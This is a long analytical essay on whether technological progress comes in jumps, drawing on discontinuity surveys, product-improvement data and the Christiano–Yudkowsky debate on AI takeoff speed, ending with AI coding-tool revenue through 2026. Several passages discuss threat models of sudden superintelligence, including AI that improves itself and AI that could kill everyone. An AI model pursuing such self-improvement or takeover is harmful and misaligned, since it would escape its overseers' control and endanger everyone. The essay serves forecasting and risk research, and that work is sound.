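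Penicillin illustrates how earlier progress can shrink the effect of a famous invention. AI Impacts found no abrupt change in American syphilis deaths when penicillin arrived, and a limited search suggested that it was not much more effective than its predecessor, nicknamed the "magic bullet". Penicillin was far less unpleasant to take, but the earlier drug had already brought much of the improvement.

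### A sample that nobody chose for its jumps

In *a prior for technological discontinuities* (2020), Sempere tried to reduce the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology, whose editors had probably not chosen them for abruptness. After reading about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, Sempere judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. Sempere considered 12 of the discontinuities big, or 24% of the sample. With so small a sample, sampling error alone would allow a true rate of big discontinuities anywhere from about 14% to 37%.

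The AI Impacts survey's test for a large, robust discontinuity is stricter than this study's test for a "big" one. Sempere guesses that about a third of the 12 would pass the stricter test, leaving 4 of 50, or 8%. A researcher from AI Impacts replied that the survey's 32% applied only to candidates that had already looked promising after some initial research. The survey had covered eight of Sempere's technologies, including seven that Sempere considered plausible big discontinuities, and found large, robust jumps in three. If three in seven of Sempere's 12 cases passed the stricter test, that would leave about five, or 10% of the sample.

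Sempere also estimated how long such jumps take to arrive. The first big discontinuity came an average of 88 years after the technology began or after 1750, whichever was later. This average leaves out printing, whose early history would dominate it. It suggests that a technology that will have a jump at some point has about a 1% chance of one each year. If only a tenth of technologies ever have a large, robust jump, the chance for an arbitrary technology is about 0.1% a year.

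These estimates rely on one person's judgement, and Sempere warns that an interest in discontinuities may have led to false positives. One commenter raised an objection like Yudkowsky's, that hindsight makes a smooth metric easy to find, and asked whether progress in large ships would have seemed continuous to the Aztecs. Sempere replied with the example of wartime radar. Each version was only somewhat better than the last, but Sempere counted radar as a discontinuity because it improved so fast and made German submarines much less effective.

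That definition includes rapid bursts that AI Impacts might not count as jumps, so comparing 24% with 32% directly would be misleading. Sempere compared broad fields with narrow ones and found the same rate of big discontinuities in both, 24%, but did not compare technologies by how they earned money.

### Steps and waits in products on sale

Products besides gas-discharge lamps have gone years without improving while people kept buying them. Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, studied 25 technologies in six markets: lighting, computer memory, monitors, printers, data transfer and car batteries. They recorded the best product on sale for each technology, judged by the quality that mattered most to customers, such as the light a lamp gives per watt. Their data cover 804 technology-years, where a technology-year is one year of one technology.

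The table gives the typical pause between improvements and the typical size of each one, converted from a logarithmic scale into ordinary gains.

| Technology | Average wait between steps | Typical gain in one step |
|---|---|---|
| Incandescent lamps | 19.7 years | 12% |
| Gas-discharge lamps | 14.0 years | 31% |
| LED lamps | 3.6 years | 40% |
| LCD monitors | 3.3 years | 65% |
| Magnetic storage | 1.3 years | 42% |
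| Inkjet printers | 2.2 years | 150% |
| Optical fibre | 1.9 years | 790% |

Sood and colleagues tested whether smooth curves could predict such progress by holding back the last five years of data for each technology. Exponential growth gave a median error of 0.45 on their logarithmic scale, and three S-shaped curves gave errors of 0.27 to 0.31. Assuming that the technologies would not improve gave an error of 0.24, and a model of steps and waits gave 0.20.

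The data may exaggerate the pauses, because Sood and colleagues assumed no minor improvements between steps. They also followed products on sale, so a company could have made steady progress in the laboratory and then released it all at once.

AI Impacts subtracts the years since the previous advance when it measures a jump, so regular steps do not count as discontinuities. After the usual wait between advances, an LED lamp would have to be 3.6 times as efficient as the one before it to be ten years ahead of trend, while an incandescent lamp would have to be only about 18% more efficient.

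Pauses can also last much longer than a few years. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) identified 23 periods of progress and 18 plateaus in eleven data series, by eye rather than with a statistical test. The periods of progress lasted 20 years on average, and plateaus often lasted decades.

Sood and colleagues also found that as the number of competing technologies in a market rose, each one tended to improve in smaller steps, with longer gaps between them. The smaller steps are consistent with the idea that competition reduces jumps. The longer gaps are harder to reconcile with Acemoglu and Linn's model, in which a more profitable market attracts more research and innovations come more often.

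One possible explanation is that rival technologies divide a limited supply of money and researchers. LED and gas-discharge lamps might each improve less often when engineers split their efforts between them, even if the best lamp on sale keeps improving. Sood and colleagues counted technologies rather than firms and lacked reliable data on market size and research spending, so their results cannot show what happens when a larger market brings more money to all the competitors.

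### Citations and small innovations

The economist Robin Hanson argues that innovation is rarely "lumpy", meaning that most progress comes from many small advances rather than a few large ones. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he measures the size of a paper's idea by how often researchers cite it. Most papers receive few citations, and the most-cited papers account for a relatively small share of the total. He says this pattern is much the same across academic fields and over time.

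Hanson also recalls a record of the best locomotives since about 1800. Progress came with some jumps, but the biggest made up only a small part of the total improvement. Hanson thinks this is because a big idea usually needs many smaller ones before it works well. Even if the original insight comes suddenly, engineers must still solve a series of practical problems, which spreads out the gains.

The locomotive record fits the AI Impacts survey, where 86% of the progress in an average trend occurred outside the large, robust jumps. But citations are an uncertain measure of technical progress. A paper may be cited thousands of times because it names a popular topic, while an improvement inside a factory may never be cited. Hanson also allows that fields may differ in some deeper way that citations do not show.

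Citations are particularly unhelpful for judging the effect of commercial payoff. If their distribution is the same in every field, it is the same whether or not small gains earn money. In that case, either payoff has little effect on how uneven research is, or citations don't reflect the effect.

### Does more effort make progress smoother?

When the survey came out, Grace listed as an open question whether trends jump less when more effort goes directly into improving them. No later study seems to have measured this. Sood and colleagues came close by examining competition, but they had no data on research spending, so they could not separate the effect of the number of rivals from the effect of the amount of work.

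The dates of the largest jumps are only weak evidence. Just one of the six large jumps after 1900 came after 1960, which might reflect the growth of organised research or the choice of trends. For example, four of the ten large jumps involved crossing the Atlantic, which could not keep producing jumps once aeroplanes, cables and missiles had done it.

A fair test would start with technologies that nobody had selected for their jumps in progress. Sempere suggests working through lists of the branches of engineering and science. For each technology, researchers would choose metrics before looking at the historical data, so that they could not favour metrics that made progress look especially smooth or abrupt.

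Researchers would also have to estimate the payoff curve separately from the capability trend. They could compare the prices of better and worse versions sold at the same time. If a printer with 10% finer resolution costs noticeably more than an otherwise similar one, small gains evidently pay. The people who judge the payoff should not know whether the technology later jumped, because it is easy to explain a jump by a payoff threshold in hindsight.

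Even with such estimates, a correlation between effort and smooth progress could be misleading, because investors may prefer fields that already advance predictably. To separate cause from effect, researchers could look for changes in demand that originate outside the field, as Acemoglu and Linn did when they used population ageing to study drug research. They could then check whether progress became smoother after the market grew. They would need to measure each jump as a multiple of the trend value as well as in years of progress, because the same jump equals fewer years when the trend is faster.

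The sample would also need to be much bigger. Suppose large jumps occur in 10% of trends with an incremental payoff and 25% of trends with a payoff threshold. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 100 independent trends of each type. That total of about 200 is five times as many as AI Impacts studied.

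## Whether general AI pays off by degrees

Past technologies give only a base rate for AI. Going further requires asking whether general AI itself pays off incrementally or only past a threshold. Christiano argued for an incremental payoff in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*. Yudkowsky went through the essay almost line by line, and in September 2021 the two argued over it in a long online chat (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

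### A slightly worse system comes first

Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one. It could do much of the same work, so it would already be worth a huge amount. The same goes for the system before that. If so, general AI pays off incrementally at every level of capability.

Competition then brings investment forward. Christiano argues that if a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, a rival could almost certainly have profited six months earlier by raising half as much to train one that merely transformed the world. The rival would have earned enormous profits for half a year. Like the makers of the imaginary fast gun, developers would add effort until they had used up the easy gains. In 2021 Christiano put yearly research spending at about $10 billion for AI and $100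 billion for computer hardware, and he expected trillions before the decisive systems appeared. A newcomer would struggle to get far ahead in such a crowded field.

Some events would count against this view. Christiano would move closer to Yudkowsky's position if research spending rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. He would also be surprised if research produced something worth far more than it cost, but not by one project worth ten times its cost if someone had picked it out because it succeeded.

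World output now doubles about every 25 years. Christiano's best-known prediction is that it will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires average growth of about 19% a year. Suppose output grows by 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% in successive years, then doubles in the fifth. It grows 2.4-fold over the first four years, so the prediction holds. If it instead grows by 3%, 5%, 10% and 15% before doubling in the fifth year, it gains only 37% over the first four, and the prediction fails. Growth speeds up every year in both cases, but the second gives much less warning of the one-year doubling.

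According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still sees about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff. Even the gradual path would be faster than almost any mainstream economist expects.

Yudkowsky expects the prediction to fail. He thinks world output could keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI kills everyone. World output is the sum of so many activities, each with its own bottlenecks, that a large improvement in one barely changes the total.

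### Most of the technology, little of the effect

Yudkowsky mainly objects that an earlier system with 95% of a later one's technology may have less than 10% of its effect. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. Nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95% of its ideas and handled 10% as many transactions. AlphaFold 2, a program from the AI company DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins, was good enough to start replacing other methods, while the first AlphaFold was not.

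An underlying ability can also improve steadily while its effects grow unevenly. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year but which people can measure only vaguely. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads only to a minor paper about a better test score, while its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society.

Christiano replies that he is not counting shared components. His claim is that earlier systems could do practically the same things, only more slowly or less well. He agrees that a missing component can turn an individual project from useless to useful. But he expects this to be rare among the leading projects, which have usually made the cheap improvements already. He also expects developers to build the first version of a product somewhat before it would be a very big deal. His example was Codex, OpenAI's program for writing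 computer code, which in 2021 he considered an impressive demonstration but not yet useful. (The two discussed a bet on whether its income would grow smoothly.)

Yudkowsky's examples refute any argument that relies only on shared components. But they are famous successes, so we can't use them to estimate how often technologies behave this way. AlphaFold also doesn't clearly support either side. Its second version astonished specialists, but the first had already surprised them and given them some notice that DeepMind was improving quickly. Christiano did not know how many people had worked on the problem, and he guessed that the program's economic value was small.

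### Rules that keep small gains off the market

Laws can create a payoff threshold, just as technology can. Yudkowsky notes that researchers can already design a vaccine in about a day, and that most of the delay comes from getting permission to sell it. An AI that designs one in an hour would therefore earn little extra. He thinks regulation has the same effect on houses, aircraft and medical devices. He uses digital money to show how a product can get past this obstacle. A 10% better version of e-gold, an early digital currency, would have been useless because e-gold was illegal, but Bitcoin was different enough to escape the regulators for a long time.

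Christiano answers that AI could improve factories, solar panels, robots, computer chips, mining equipment, power lines and everything that goes into a data centre. Some governments may refuse to build them, but he doubts that all will. He also thinks AI could reach a few hundred billion dollars a year in revenue just by attracting money that companies already spend on technology research.

Both forces affect driverless cars. In a later conversation with Christiano and Cotra, Yudkowsky said that a car able to handle 99% of road situations would have almost no economic value. He added that it would be valuable in a new city that kept all other cars out, but that nobody would get permission to build such a city. A less drastic option is to run driverless taxis only in chosen areas, as Waymo was already doing on a small scale in 2021. Rules may slow the growth of such a market, but they don't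 necessarily stop an incomplete technology from earning money.

If Yudkowsky is right about regulation, revenue is a poor test of his wider view. After the 2021 chat, Christiano thought that Yudkowsky did not really expect an AI to suddenly earn a fortune, but did think one might suddenly become able to end the world. Regulation and slow adoption would hold back an AI's earnings but not its ability to end the world, so steady growth in sales would fit both men's expectations.

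### Off to one side of the money

Total spending on a field may also be a poor guide to spending on the part that turns out to matter. Yudkowsky gives two examples: the Wright brothers' aeroplane cost very little compared with all research on machines for travel, and the first nuclear reactor cost very little compared with all military research. He thinks AI companies could likewise spend a trillion dollars while the decisive system begins as an odd prototype somewhere else.

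Yudkowsky argues that this would be impossible only if investors knew which path leads to powerful AI and pursued every profitable part of it as soon as they could. He doubts that people have that much foresight. He says that even financial markets react late to bad news, though they let far more people act on a forecast than the chip industry does. He had read about the troubles of Evergrande, a Chinese property company, several weeks before they caused sharp falls in share prices. Christiano pointed out that the market had drifted down 2.5% over the two weeks before it dropped a further 1.5%. Yudkowsky replied that he meant the much wider swings in investments closely tied to Evergrande.

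Christiano reads the Wright brothers' story differently. In his view, few people worked on aeroplanes at first because they were not yet important. The Wrights' aeroplane had to become much better before it mattered, and as it improved, flying became an industry with many competitors. He expects AI to resemble computers, cars, rockets, solar panels and most other technologies in this respect. The most extreme comparison he finds plausible is nuclear weapons, and even those took years and tens of billions of dollars to develop.

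Even in a crowded field, a new approach can overtake the established one if it improves faster. Christiano acknowledges this, but he bets that people will usually start using the new approach while it is still slightly worse, rather than when it is already far better. In the earlier formula for a hidden trend, this means he expects the entry year to come no later than the overtaking year, which leaves no jump. Aeroplanes were an exception on Atlantic routes because they lacked the range to make the crossing. The question for AI is whether a similar limitation could keep a promising approach out of use while it overtakes the established one.

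Yudkowsky concedes that powerful AI might be developed in an industry that already attracts heavy investment. He doubts that this would prevent large leads, because the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC was ahead of its rivals in 2021 even though they were investing billions. Christiano agrees that a firm can pull ahead in such an industry, but thinks it is hard.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's most frequent example is human evolution. He says chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's technology but far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world. He and Nate Soares argued in a 2025 book that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. The book's online supplement, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, adds that human brains are only three or four times larger than chimpanzee brains and contain no special module for engineering.

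The human and chimpanzee lineages separated about seven million years ago. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares this with roughly 500 million years of animal evolution. If AI research since 1955 followed the same proportions, AI would go from chimpanzee level to human level in about a year. But there is no good reason to expect AI research to follow the same proportions as evolution.

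Christiano answers that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for what makes humans powerful. A chimpanzee gained little from inventing tools or passing on knowledge, so evolution might never have favoured a small change that would have made chimpanzees much better at both. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares this to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department, so its sales leap when it finally does. AI developers are unlikely to make such a mistake, because they try to make every version useful.

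AI Impacts gives a similar answer and questions how much cleverer individual humans are than other animals. People may owe much of their success to language, which lets a whole group benefit from one person's discovery.

Yudkowsky accepts that evolution was selecting for something else, but he emphasizes that the skills that helped people chip flint and outwit each other were also enough for building nuclear reactors. Small changes to a brain can therefore bring competence in many fields at once, and AI developers might come across a similar change. They might find weaker but still broadly useful systems first, but he sees no reason to assume they must.

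In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo examines Christiano's answer more closely. He asks whether simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and whether people will always pursue simple changes that make AI much more useful. He gives rough probabilities of 50% and 30%, respectively.

There may be another reason why chimpanzees lack advanced culture: it might not have been very useful to them. Ngo cites experiments by Lewis and Laland on how the value of culture depends on accurate copying. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the average number of learners up to and including the first who gets it wrong is:

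average length of the chain = 1 ÷ (1 − p)

At 90% accuracy the chain has 10 learners, at 95% it has 20, and at 99% it has 100, so the last few points of accuracy add far more learners than the earlier ones. If AI has abilities like this, their usefulness could rise steeply even if developers selected for it all along, because small gains at high accuracy would make them much more useful.

Ngo also doubts that researchers will notice every simple improvement. Many researchers dismissed neural networks, the basis of modern AI, for years after the 1969 book *Perceptrons* described their limits. Developers today design AI systems only at a high level and leave the details to automatic training, so they may not understand what a system lacks. They may also be unable to specify the skill they want, so they have to train for something easier to measure. Training could then miss useful abilities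 for much the same reasons evolution did.

Growth in computing power could make such an oversight more or less serious. If computing power can substitute for a missing idea, its steady growth will smooth progress. If ideas help more when there is more computing power, an idea that arrives late will cause a bigger jump than it would have earlier. Ngo leans towards the second possibility, and the finding by Gundlach and colleagues that the transformer's advantage grew with scale supports him.

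One reply to Ngo's post argues that what developers select for matters more than how skilfully they search. Even if they searched as blindly as evolution, they would keep the most useful versions, so usefulness should rise continuously. This argument holds only if small improvements towards the missing ability are useful in themselves. Ngo's example of copying suggests that they may have some value, but not much until late in the process.

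Human evolution is good evidence that a modest change in design can have enormous effects. It is much weaker evidence about whether useful but less capable AI systems will come first, because nobody was trying to build or sell such systems while humans evolved. Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

### AlphaGo

AlphaGo is a more direct test because people built it on purpose. In 2016, DeepMind's program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Yudkowsky counts this as a clear break with the trend. Christiano thinks people overestimate the break, although his own estimate grew as he worked through the numbers.

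Go players measure differences in skill in stones, the extra pieces a weaker player may receive as a handicap. From 1980 to 2015, the best programs gained about one stone a year. Christiano and colleagues compare the best program of 2012 with an early version of AlphaGo, which came about four years later and was four or five stones stronger. Extra computing power during play accounted for about one of those stones, so this version was close to the trend.

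DeepMind kept improving the program. By 2017 a successor that learned only by playing against itself was rated about 3,200 Elo points above the best program of 2012. Christiano estimates that Go programs had previously gained about 200 points a year, which gives:

3,200 ÷ 200 − 5 = 11 years ahead of trend

Faster hardware accounts for at least two of those years, and testing programs against versions of themselves tends to exaggerate differences among the strongest programs. Christiano first suggested that the program was five or six years ahead, then seven to nine, and finally about ten. A lead of about ten years would just meet AI Impacts' threshold for a discontinuity.

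Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had chosen to measure Go skill in stones only after AlphaGo, because stones made progress look predictable. Christiano replied that the graph of Go progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. That supports the trend well, but it is weaker support for the exact size of the jump, because the ratings of the strongest programs are uncertain.

Christiano attributes the jump to thin investment. Individual programmers had written many of the best earlier programs before a large laboratory took up the problem with a team of engineers and far more computing power. Adding 15 people to a field with one programmer multiplies yearly effort by 16, while adding them to a field of 10,000 raises it by only 0.15%. He therefore expects such jumps to become rarer as a field becomes more valuable.

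Yudkowsky largely accepts this description but does not find it reassuring. Companies were spending billions on better software before AlphaGo, yet no other medium-sized team with comparable computing power was trying to build a system like it. Whether the field was crowded depends on whether we define it as software in general or as programs that play Go. The same ambiguity will arise for any new approach to AI. Observers may know that the industry as a whole is crowded without knowing whether many teams are working on the approach that will matter most.

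The example supports Christiano's explanation better than it supports his forecast. Low investment seems to explain much of the jump, but developers could rule out another only if they knew which approach would be important next. AI Impacts cautions against drawing strong conclusions from any single jump, since AI was advancing in many other areas without an obvious break.

### Matching a human worker

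Even if AI improves smoothly, its value might jump when it becomes slightly better than people. An employer has little use for a machine that does a job slightly worse than a human at the same cost, but might replace the whole staff once the machine is slightly better. AI Impacts considers this argument weak because people differ in skill and jobs consist of many tasks. A program may outperform a beginner long before it outperforms an expert, and may be excellent at drafting letters while still poor at dealing with angry customers.

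The payoff depends partly on how easily an employer can divide a job. In a hypothetical job of ten equally costly tasks, a machine can do some of them as well as a person for a tenth of the cost. Dividing the work may add a cost, because somebody has to pass it back and forth and check it. In the third column of the table, this added cost is a fifth of the job's original cost.

| Tasks the machine can do | Saving if dividing the job is free | Saving if dividing it costs a fifth of the job | Saving if one worker must do everything |
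|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | None | None |
| 5 | 45% | 25% | None |
| 9 | 81% | 61% | None |
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Automating each additional task saves the same amount if the job can be divided among workers at no extra cost. But if one worker must do all ten tasks, the savings come only when the tenth is automated. Most jobs probably fall between these cases, with some early savings and a final gain when the worker is no longer needed.

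Ngo argues that AI may be useful earlier than an animal with similar gaps in its abilities, because people can do whatever the AI cannot, whereas a wild animal must do everything necessary to survive. For example, AI Impacts notes that drivers used computers to navigate long before computers could drive. But it also notes that people cannot use every strength of a machine. If a computer reacts much faster than a driver but steers badly, the driver cannot easily combine its fast reactions with human steering.

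A machine that replaces a whole worker may be far better than that worker at some tasks, because its weakest skill determined when it could take over. Christiano expects people to be adding little to the output of a process by the time they leave it. Yudkowsky answers that this is not how cars replaced horses or how programs overtook people at Go. In both cases, the animal or person was doing the whole job rather than a shrinking part of it.

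### One product or many services

The engineer Eric Drexler expects advanced AI to consist of many narrow services rather than one agent that can do everything. Some would translate text or recognise images, while others would interpret requests, test new systems or monitor old ones. Developing a new skill would be a separate service from using it. Hanson, in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, compares this to an economy of many firms. He notes that people have often predicted that a few giant companies would take over every industry, and that most economists now disagree. Firms tend to do for themselves only what they need to coordinate closely, and buy the rest.

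Hanson usually argues that innovation comes in small pieces, while Drexler usually argues that tasks do. If separate companies sell separate services, their advances should partly average out. Suppose there are 100 equally large services, each with an independent 10% chance of doubling its revenue in a year. Total revenue will usually grow by between 7% and 13%. If all 100 instead depend on one model and improve together, total revenue has a 10% chance of doubling and a 90% chance of not growing. Average growth is the same in both cases, but it is far less smooth in the second.

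Hanson quotes several critics of Drexler's plan. Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, expects separate services to arrive first, and a single general agent to outperform them later at most tasks. In fields such as image recognition, systems that learned a whole task had already beaten those that engineers assembled from parts. Another critic argues that many services will need the same abilities, so combining the services would be more efficient. Peter McCluskey, who is mildly persuaded by Drexler, worries that dividing a task such as curing cancer into parts that people can check might delay the cure by hours or even months.

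Hanson replies that even the best learning systems have a lot of internal structure, and that larger ones will need more. So far, though, the market has favoured general models. The same language model can now translate, write code and interpret images, tasks that Drexler listed as separate services. One improvement to such a model can therefore affect many products. But the payoff from a single general model can still be incremental, because its developer can sell it for translation first and for harder work later.

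### Thresholds in an unknown place

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the dispute in the online supplement to their book, after several years of rapid progress in language models. They acknowledge that some measures have risen smoothly, including the length of the tasks AI can complete. That length, tracked by the research group METR, has roughly followed an exponential curve. They still think AI will probably pass critical thresholds, like the one in a nuclear chain reaction. The reaction dies out if each splitting atom causes, on average, slightly less than one more to split, and runs away if it causes slightly more, although the physics barely changes.

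They do not know where AI's thresholds are. Crossing one might take better long-term memory, the ability to keep learning, a model a few times larger, or a new design that takes another decade to develop. AI that improves itself could be another threshold. They expect superintelligent AI to be fatal whether it arrives quickly or slowly, so their case for danger does not depend on any of these. A possible threshold matters to them mainly as a reason to act early.

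This prediction is hard to test because people who expect a threshold also expect smooth progress before it, so such progress is only weak evidence against their view. Christiano had made a similar complaint in 2021, when he asked Yudkowsky to name something unusual that AI would do before the very end. Yudkowsky replied that both of them would forecast the near future by extending existing trends. The possibility of a threshold justifies caution, but without an independent way to locate the threshold, we can't use that possibility to estimate how large or likely a jump would be.

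### A paradigm that earns little until late

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives a more specific reason why today's earnings might not lead smoothly to superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He expects it to come from a new learning method that resembles the human brain rather than from language models.

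Language models became useful early because they learn by imitating human writing. Byrnes thinks this gives them a natural limit near existing human knowledge. A system that learns more like a brain would have to work things out for itself, so its early versions would be much less useful. Few people would pay for it, or even notice it, until it could do something that language models could not. By then it might need very little work to become superintelligent.

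An established product can thus create a payoff threshold for its successor, as cheap coal power did for solar panels. The better language models become, the more a new method must achieve before anyone buys it. Solar panels sold for use in satellites and lighthouses before they could compete with coal, and Byrnes allows that an early version of the new AI might similarly find profitable work in robotics.

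Byrnes guesses that going from a seemingly irrelevant system to superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress based on language models, assumes millions. In calendar time, he expects the transition to take two years at most, and possibly almost no time if a single training run passes both points. He also thinks that training such a system might require only one gaming graphics processor. A small team would then have little need for revenue, and its engineers would gain more from improving the system than from preparing it for sale. Superintelligence might therefore arrive before any commercial version.

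If this argument is right, two of the forces that Christiano relies on would be absent, because early sales would not attract competitors and the need for money would not push developers to sell. Byrnes admits that it is rare for people to suddenly make a breakthrough with extreme profit potential that they could have made years earlier. He cites Bitcoin, wheeled suitcases, a newly shaped baseball bat and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions as exceptions. But he is convinced by the example of the human brain that at least one powerful learning method remains undiscovered.

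One commenter on his post doubted that existing human knowledge limits language models. Developers can also train them on problems that nobody has solved, as long as a proof checker, an experiment or the market can reward a correct answer.

Several other commenters questioned the step from "useful" to "superintelligent". One expects a slower takeoff and asks what would exist before the complete version of the new method. Presumably there would be incomplete versions, which developers might combine with language models and sell. Another likewise expects general AI to be a language model with some additions. In that case, the new method could earn money by improving language models, without having to beat them first.

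Byrnes replies that a gradual takeoff would require some obstacle that lets a system become impressive but keeps it from becoming superintelligent despite hundreds of person-years of work, and he cannot think of one. In a note added in July 2026, he argues that language models improved over a long series of steps largely because they depend on data and computing power, a dependence that a brain-like system would not share. But nobody has built such a system, so its early obstacles are hard to predict. A commenter objected that Byrnes's most controversial claims rested mainly on intuition.

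The commenters also disagreed about timing. One argued that if language models fall short, there is no special reason to expect a better method within ten years, since neuroscientists have long studied the brain without finding its central algorithm. Another replied that experiments are becoming much cheaper. About 3 × 10²³ calculations, perhaps as many as a human brain performs in a lifetime, cost roughly $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 in 2030. The second commenter thought that the falling cost alone should not raise the chance of success within ten years above about 25%.

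Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, estimates the wait in another way. Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes about AI, uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. One version of the rule gives:

chance of a successor within t years = t ÷ (t + years since the last advance)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the chance of an equally important advance is 25% within three years and 50% within nine. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance is 25% within about five years and 50% within sixteen. The rule is crude because it uses little more than the date of the last advance, but it gives no support to the idea that a new paradigm must be decades away.

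Alexander nevertheless expects a new paradigm to continue the existing trend. As long as larger language models keep improving, the leading companies have little reason to risk money on something else. If progress stalls, they will try the alternatives they already know about, and the one that works will probably start near the level where language models stopped and improve at a similar rate. Lamp technologies replaced one another in much the same way.

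However, one part of his argument could point towards a jump. Five years passed between the invention of the transformer and the release of ChatGPT, and developers spent most of them building larger models. Companies that already own huge data centres could give a new method the same computing power almost at once. Years of visible progress might then take only months, even if the method would have advanced gradually in a world with less computing power. Whether Alexander or Byrnes is closer to the truth depends on how well the new method works before anyone scales it up. In either case, language model sales would give little warning, and early signs would be more likely to appear in research demonstrations and small markets such as robotics.

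## What AI products have earned as models improved

In 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed a bet on income from OpenAI's coding program, Codex. Christiano guessed that it would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky suggested that it might be jumpier. He added that he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two and programmers everywhere adopted it.

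Christiano and Yudkowsky never agreed on terms for a bet. Christiano thought a bet on income might be unfair to Yudkowsky, because programmers could be slow to adopt a tool even if its abilities improved in jumps. Yudkowsky pointed out that competition could keep sellers' income far below the value of their products.

### Income from coding tools

GitHub Copilot, a Microsoft product that first ran on Codex, suggests code as a programmer types. It went on sale in June 2022 for $10 a month, and Microsoft reported more than 400,000 subscribers about a month later. Even if only a quarter of them paid after the free trial, Copilot would have been earning $12 million a year, so it started above Christiano's range.

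Microsoft reported 1.3 million paying subscribers in January 2024 and 4.7 million in January 2026. The latter was up 75% from a year earlier, which implies about 2.7 million in January 2025. The number roughly doubled each year, much as Christiano had guessed income would.

Two later products, Cursor and Claude Code, grew much faster. Cursor is a code editor with AI built in. Its founders took a year to reach $1 million in yearly revenue, according to 鲍 in *AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*. Revenue grew about tenfold in 2025, passing $1 billion, and reportedly reached $2.7 billion by about mid-2026. Anthropic released Claude Code, which carries out whole programming tasks, in mid-2025. Within six months it was earning $1 billion a year, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, and inter.capital puts the figure at $2.5 billion by February 2026. Cursor's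 yearly revenue was then about $500 million lower.

The table compares these figures with Christiano's guess, on the assumption that income had already reached $10 million a year when the two men spoke. The Copilot column is based on a price of $10 a month for every subscriber, although business customers pay more.

| Yearly income, $ million | Christiano's guess | Copilot | Cursor | Claude Code |
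|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 50 | 160 | About 1 | Not on sale |
| Early 2025 | 100 | 320 | About 100 | Not on sale |
| Early 2026 | 200 | 560 | About 2,000 | 2,500 |

By early 2026 the three tools together earned about $5 billion a year, 25 times the guess. At one doubling a year, Christiano's curve would have taken over four more years to reach that level. The total would be higher if it included OpenAI's newer coding agent, also called Codex. La República's *Ingresos anualizados de OpenAI superan los US$40.000 millones antes de OPI* (2026) describes a strong rise in demand for the agent, but OpenAI's revenue totals do not list its income separately.

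The three tools' combined income is a fairer measure than Claude Code's alone, because every new product starts from zero. Combined income grew 2.6-fold during 2024 and twelvefold during 2025. That put it at roughly four times the level expected from the 2024 trend, or about a year and a half ahead. This estimate is rough because the trend covers only one year.

The curve fits Christiano's general view better than Yudkowsky's. Weak coding tools found paying customers early, and stronger ones entered an existing market. However, Christiano badly underestimated the speed, and the burst in 2025 somewhat supports the word "jumpier". Yudkowsky's suggestion is hard to score because it allowed for both stagnation and a sudden boom.

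The burst came as coding tools turned from assistants into agents, which take a goal, write the code, test it and fix the bugs. An agent can do far more paid work in a day than a program that finishes a line of code. According to 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, business users of Anthropic's Claude who did not use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average in the third quarter of 2026, while the top 5% of those who did spent about 20 times as much.

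Most of this spending depends on use. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from usage charges, and 20% came from subscriptions. Microsoft also charges by use for some AI features, and *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that use of its paid credits for GitHub's agents more than doubled. Under such pricing, a company whose model can take on a few more tasks earns a little more money almost at once, as an incremental payoff requires.

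### Company revenue and investment

AI companies often report a run rate, which is sales over a short recent period scaled up to a full year. Futurum Group puts Anthropic's run rate at $87 million in January 2024, $1 billion that December and $9 billion at the end of 2025, so it grew ninefold in 2025. At that pace, it would have reached about $22 billion by late May 2026. It was $47 billion, about four months ahead of the 2025 pace.

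Anthropic's lead over the 2025 trend then shrank to two months. By the end of October, its run rate was about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), against $56 billion on the trend. Anthropic also warns in its filing that growth may slow sharply, according to Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (2026).

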